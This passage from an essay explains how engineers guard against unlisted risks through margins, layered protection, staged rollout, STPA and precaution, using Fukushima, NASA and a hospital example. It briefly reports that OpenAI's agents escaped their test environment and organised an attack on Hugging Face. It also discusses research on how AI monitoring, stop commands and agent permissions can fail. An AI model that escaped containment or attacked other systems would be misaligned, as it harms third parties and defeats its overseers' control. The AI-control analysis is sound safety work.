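| New technology and extreme time pressure; cost or schedule ranks well above safety | up to 9 | Molniya and Soyuz |

Suppose analysts calculate that a new spacecraft has a one in 500 chance of being lost, and its margin ratio is 4. The unlisted risk is then 4/500, or one in 125, and the total is 5/500, or one in 100. If the total risk must not exceed one in 500, the calculated risk can be at most one in 2,500.

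The table is based on a few programmes, most of them in space. The row for a shuttle programme that puts safety first is a guess, because nobody has observed one. The Delta row gives a ratio of 1, but Benjamin and colleagues' own estimate for Delta implies a ratio of 0. To choose the right row, managers may have to admit that they rank the schedule above safety.

Multiplying by a fixed ratio also assumes that unlisted risks shrink when engineers reduce the known ones. Benjamin and colleagues argue that this often happens because many repairs have broad effects. After the *Columbia* accident, NASA began photographing the shuttle's surface in orbit to look for foam damage, and the photographs could also reveal damage from tiny meteoroids and space debris. But Benjamin and colleagues concede that a narrow repair doesn't reduce the unlisted risks. Suppose the spacecraft's engineers duplicate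 some parts and cut the calculated risk from one in 500 to one in 5,000. The formula now gives a total of one in 1,000. If duplicating the parts did nothing about the unlisted causes, their probability is still one in 125, and the real total is about one in 120. It would be safer to keep the original margin until there is evidence that the unlisted risk has dropped.

Engineers can also build in a physical margin, which doesn't require them to estimate the unlisted risk. If groundwater enters the hospital's basement at no more than 12 cubic metres an hour, the hospital can buy pumps that remove 24. These would handle extra water from any source, up to their capacity, but they would be no help in a power cut. A higher sea wall at Fukushima would have stopped higher waves of any origin, but it would not have protected the plant from a fire.

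### Layers of protection

Drouin and colleagues explain that the NRC relies on monitoring and defence in depth, as well as margins, to deal with unknown ways of failing. Defence in depth means using several protective layers so that the failure of one does not by itself cause disaster. In a typical reactor, metal tubes hold the fuel, a steel vessel holds the tubes, and a containment building surrounds the vessel. If an unknown chemical reaction cracked the tubes, the vessel and the building would still hold back the radioactive material.

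This works against any cause that leaves at least one adequate layer intact. Suppose each of n layers has a probability p of failing on its own, and there is also a probability c that a single cause disables all of them. The probability of losing every layer is

c + (1 − c)pⁿ

If each layer has a one in ten chance of failing independently, and there is a one in 100 chance that a single cause disables every layer, the probability that three layers all fail is about 1.1 percent. A fourth layer lowers it only to about 1.01 percent, and adding more cannot bring it below 1 percent. Making the layers different from one another, so that fewer causes can disable them all, would help more than adding another of the same kind.

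*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an airliner safeguard that could be disabled by the hazard it was meant to protect against. The manufacturer of the airliner's lithium-ion batteries expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. A control system should have opened valves to carry the smoke away from the cabin. The valves did not move because the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered the control system.

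Fukushima had several layers of protection and lost many of them to one event. The earthquake cut the power from the grid, and the tsunami then knocked out the backup power, so cooling systems and instruments failed together. The containment and the evacuation were supposed to be separate protections, but staff had to vent the containment to relieve the pressure inside, and Siu notes that they delayed venting until they had confirmed that people nearby had left. Having several reactors on a site also provides little backup. Siu and colleagues reviewed 50 earthquakes that affected nuclear plants and found that an earthquake that affected one reactor typically affected all the others on the site.

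Containment puts a barrier around a danger to limit how far harm can spread, whatever starts it. It can fail if the same cause also damages the barrier, or if the harm gets out through an opening that people need, such as a vent or a network connection. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents left their test environment through a flaw in software that the company used.

A company's rules can be a shared weakness too. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) models an AI company whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. The same people set the agent's permissions, the requirements for reviewing its code and the threshold for alerts. If they relax all three to speed up work, every safeguard weakens at once, even though nothing has broken and each change seemed reasonable. Carlucci and colleagues built the model from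 public documents, so it shows how this could happen but not that it has happened at any company.

### Starting small and watching

In staged deployment, people use a new system in a few places first, watch it, and expand only if it works. They don't have to know what might go wrong, provided that failures appear early, happen often enough to notice, and are small enough to survive.

Suppose a group of 500 hospitals tries a new pump controller in five of them for two years, which gives ten years of use in total. If a hidden fault causes a flood on average once every five years of use, the trial has an 86 percent chance of revealing it. If the fault causes a flood once every 200 years of use, the chance is 5 percent, yet the group would have two or three floods a year once every hospital had the controller. The trial would also miss a seal that takes five years to dissolve, and any problem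 that appears only when hundreds of controllers run the same update on the same night.

Somebody must also be able to stop or reverse the expansion. Carlucci and colleagues reviewed safety frameworks and other documents published by leading AI developers. The documents name someone who can approve the internal use of a model before a full audit is complete, but nobody who can restrict its use. Such a person may exist inside the companies, but outsiders can't check. Carlucci and colleagues also point out that a new model can immediately make monitoring less reliable, because staff adjusted the monitors to the old one. A company that replaces its model would therefore have to go back to an early stage, even if the product looks the same.

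Siu imagines regulators in ancient Crete reviewing Daedalus's plan to fly on wings of feathers and wax. No regulation applies to the plan, it has no layers of protection, nobody knows its margins, and the list of scenarios is incomplete. The regulators could monitor the flight, but in the myth the first clear sign of trouble came too late to act on, when Icarus fell into the sea.

### Preparing for the consequences

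All-hazards preparedness means planning for consequences that many causes share. A hospital can practise moving its patients, and keep a generator on the roof and a petrol-driven pump in a shed, without identifying what might cut the power. Like the analysis of critical systems such as the food supply, this approach starts from what people cannot do without. It covers any cause whose consequences resemble those in the plan. It fails if the cause also disables the responders, or if the harm takes a form nobody planned for.

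The disaster at Fukushima damaged the reactors and also hampered the emergency response. Staff lost communications and had to send messengers. A plan that assumed clear roads, working telephones and help from the neighbouring reactor would have been little use.

Analysts also usually assumed that a reactor without any electricity would soon melt. One study of an American plant, Peach Bottom, estimated that core damage would start after one hour, but at Fukushima, two of the three reactors that melted lasted more than a day. Siu warns that if analysts treat a total loss of power as "game over" in their models, planners may see no point in training people for what they could still do afterwards. American plants have since stocked portable pumps and generators, which could be useful after a flood, a fire or an event nobody anticipated.

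### Working backwards from unacceptable losses

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from Nancy Leveson's group at MIT, helps analysts decide where to put safeguards. Accidents can happen even when every part works, so analysts using STPA do not begin by asking which part might break. Leveson and Thomas give the example of rental cars on Washington State ferries. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off. The ferry's motion triggered the device, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks could be found.

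Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent. They then identify hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions, and turn each one into a constraint. For the hospital, the loss might be harm to patients when the basement equipment fails, and the hazard would be water reaching that equipment. One constraint is that water must stay below the equipment. Another is that if water does reach it, somebody must find out and act before patients are harmed.

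Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what information comes back. In the hospital, a controller uses the float switch to decide when to run the pumps, and a technician can take over when the alarm sounds. The analysts then ask when each command would be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas list four ways a command can be unsafe, shown here for the command that starts the backup pump.

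| How the command can be unsafe | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when the system needs it | The water rises but the controller does not start the backup |
| The controller gives it when it should not | The backup starts while the technician has the outlet pipe open, and it pumps water into the basement |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The backup starts after the water has reached the equipment |
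| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The controller stops the backup while water is still coming in |

Finally, the analysts look for reasons each of these might happen. The controller may have bad information or follow a bad rule, its command may not arrive, or the pump may not respond. The open outlet pipe is a good find because no component has failed and the hospital's original table had no row for it. It also leads to the constraint that the pump must not run while the outlet is open, which protects the basement no matter why the pipe was opened.

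The shared electrical panel is harder to find. Analysts would list "no power" as a reason for the controller, the pumps and the alarm to fail, but they would still have to notice that the power comes from the same panel. Leveson and Thomas say that a control structure does not typically show purely physical relationships, such as how close together components are or how a fire might spread. At Fukushima, much of the backup equipment failed together because of where it stood. A diagram of the plant could have shown every command correctly without showing that the equipment's location was a risk.

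Leveson and Thomas claim that STPA can identify "unknown unknowns" early in development, and that in every comparison it found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) supports only part of this. Participants who used STPA scored 12 percent higher on effectiveness than those who used failure mode and effects analysis, but took 22 minutes longer. Compared with those who used fault trees, they scored 21 percent higher and took 28 minutes longer. The experiment compared the methods only with one another, not with everything that could go wrong. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) suggests comparing the causes that analysts identify with the hazards that occur over a system's lifetime, but notes that such studies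 are difficult.

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to their imaginary AI company. Their six losses included the loss of human control over the company's code or infrastructure, and their eight hazards included safeguards that do not match what the model can do. Their control structure had a safety team, a software engineer and the AI agent, which changes the code. One unsafe command they found was an order from the safety team to stop the agent, given after the agent had done harm. The order might come late because the approval procedure is slow or a warning sits in a queue. Public documents suggest that human review can begin about 30 minutes after an agent finishes a session, and by then automated systems may have passed its code on to others.

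One proposed constraint would require a company to slow down an AI agent or hold back its output if the agent works faster than people can detect and stop it. The company wouldn't need to know why the agent would do harm, so the constraint would apply equally to an agent with the wrong goals, one that hackers had taken over and one that had misunderstood a careless instruction.

Carlucci and colleagues still had to decide what to put in the diagram. None of the seven commands they analysed goes from one agent to another, so the analysis has no entry for agents that organise themselves, although their background material lists communication between agents as a known risk. They published the analysis in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents organised the attack on Hugging Face. The six losses are the developer's own, such as lost revenue or damage to its reputation, so an attack on another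 company would count only through its effects on the developer. They drew this boundary to keep the analysis manageable, but it shows that analysts have to imagine who might be harmed as well as how.

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) used STPA to list ways of losing control of AI. They say they have not yet fully addressed systems with several agents, AI that modifies its own training, or systems with no single controller. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts would plausibly draw a different structure and find different hazards. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) acknowledges that analysts' values and assumptions also affect the results of a related method.

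### Precaution and its own unlisted risks

All of these safeguards let a plan go ahead. The precautionary argument is that some plans should be stopped, or at least delayed, because of dangers that nobody has listed.

People who argue for delaying a new technology don't have to show that it is dangerous. They can point out that it has no record, so nobody can put a low upper limit on the risk from causes that haven't been identified. People usually accept this risk because they can learn from early accidents, as rocket engineers did. But if the first accident could permanently ruin a region's water supply, or end humanity, the lesson would come too late. People who wait can usually still go ahead later, perhaps with better information, but they can't reverse a decision to expose themselves to a permanent danger.

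Suppose a company offers to inject the ground with a sealant that would keep water out of the hospital's basement for good and save $20,000 a year. Nobody could remove the sealant later. The hospital estimates a 1 percent chance that it would poison the town's groundwater, which would cost $50 million, and expects ten years of trials elsewhere to reveal half of such problems. Waiting for the trials would cost $200,000 in lost savings but avoid an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.5 × $50 million = $250,000, so the hospital should wait.

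If the chance of poisoning were 0.5 percent, waiting would avoid an expected loss of only $125,000, and the hospital should go ahead. The decision therefore depends on a probability that nobody can estimate well. Defenders of precaution can reply that this uncertainty is a reason to give the higher estimate more weight, since waiting unnecessarily would only forgo some savings, while poisoning the supply would leave a town without water. This argument is even stronger for human extinction, because no later savings could make up for it.

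Opponents can use the same argument against waiting, which has unlisted risks too. While the hospital waits, it depends on pumps and an alarm that share a panel nobody has checked, and a patient's death in a flood is as irreversible as poisoning the groundwater. When NASA gave up Freon to protect the environment, the risk to shuttle crews rose for a reason nobody had expected. Carlucci and colleagues classify stopping an AI agent that is working normally as an unsafe command, because it could interrupt an operation and leave data corrupted. False alarms could also make people less willing to obey the next order to stop.

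A technology that people reject might have protected them from something worse, such as a pandemic or an asteroid. Any option, including doing nothing, could conceivably lead to a catastrophe that nobody listed, so a rule against every option that could do so would forbid every option.

This defeats precaution as a universal rule, but it doesn't show that the two options are equally risky. Kaplan and Garrick's argument has the same gap. People have run pumps in basements for generations, and a pump failure usually floods one building. The sealant has no track record and could ruin a whole town's water. That is a good reason to be more careful with the sealant, even though both options have unlisted risks.

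This reason to wait is weaker if the hospital would learn nothing by waiting. If ten years of trials could not reveal any of the sealant's problems, the hospital would lose $200,000 and then face the same decision again.
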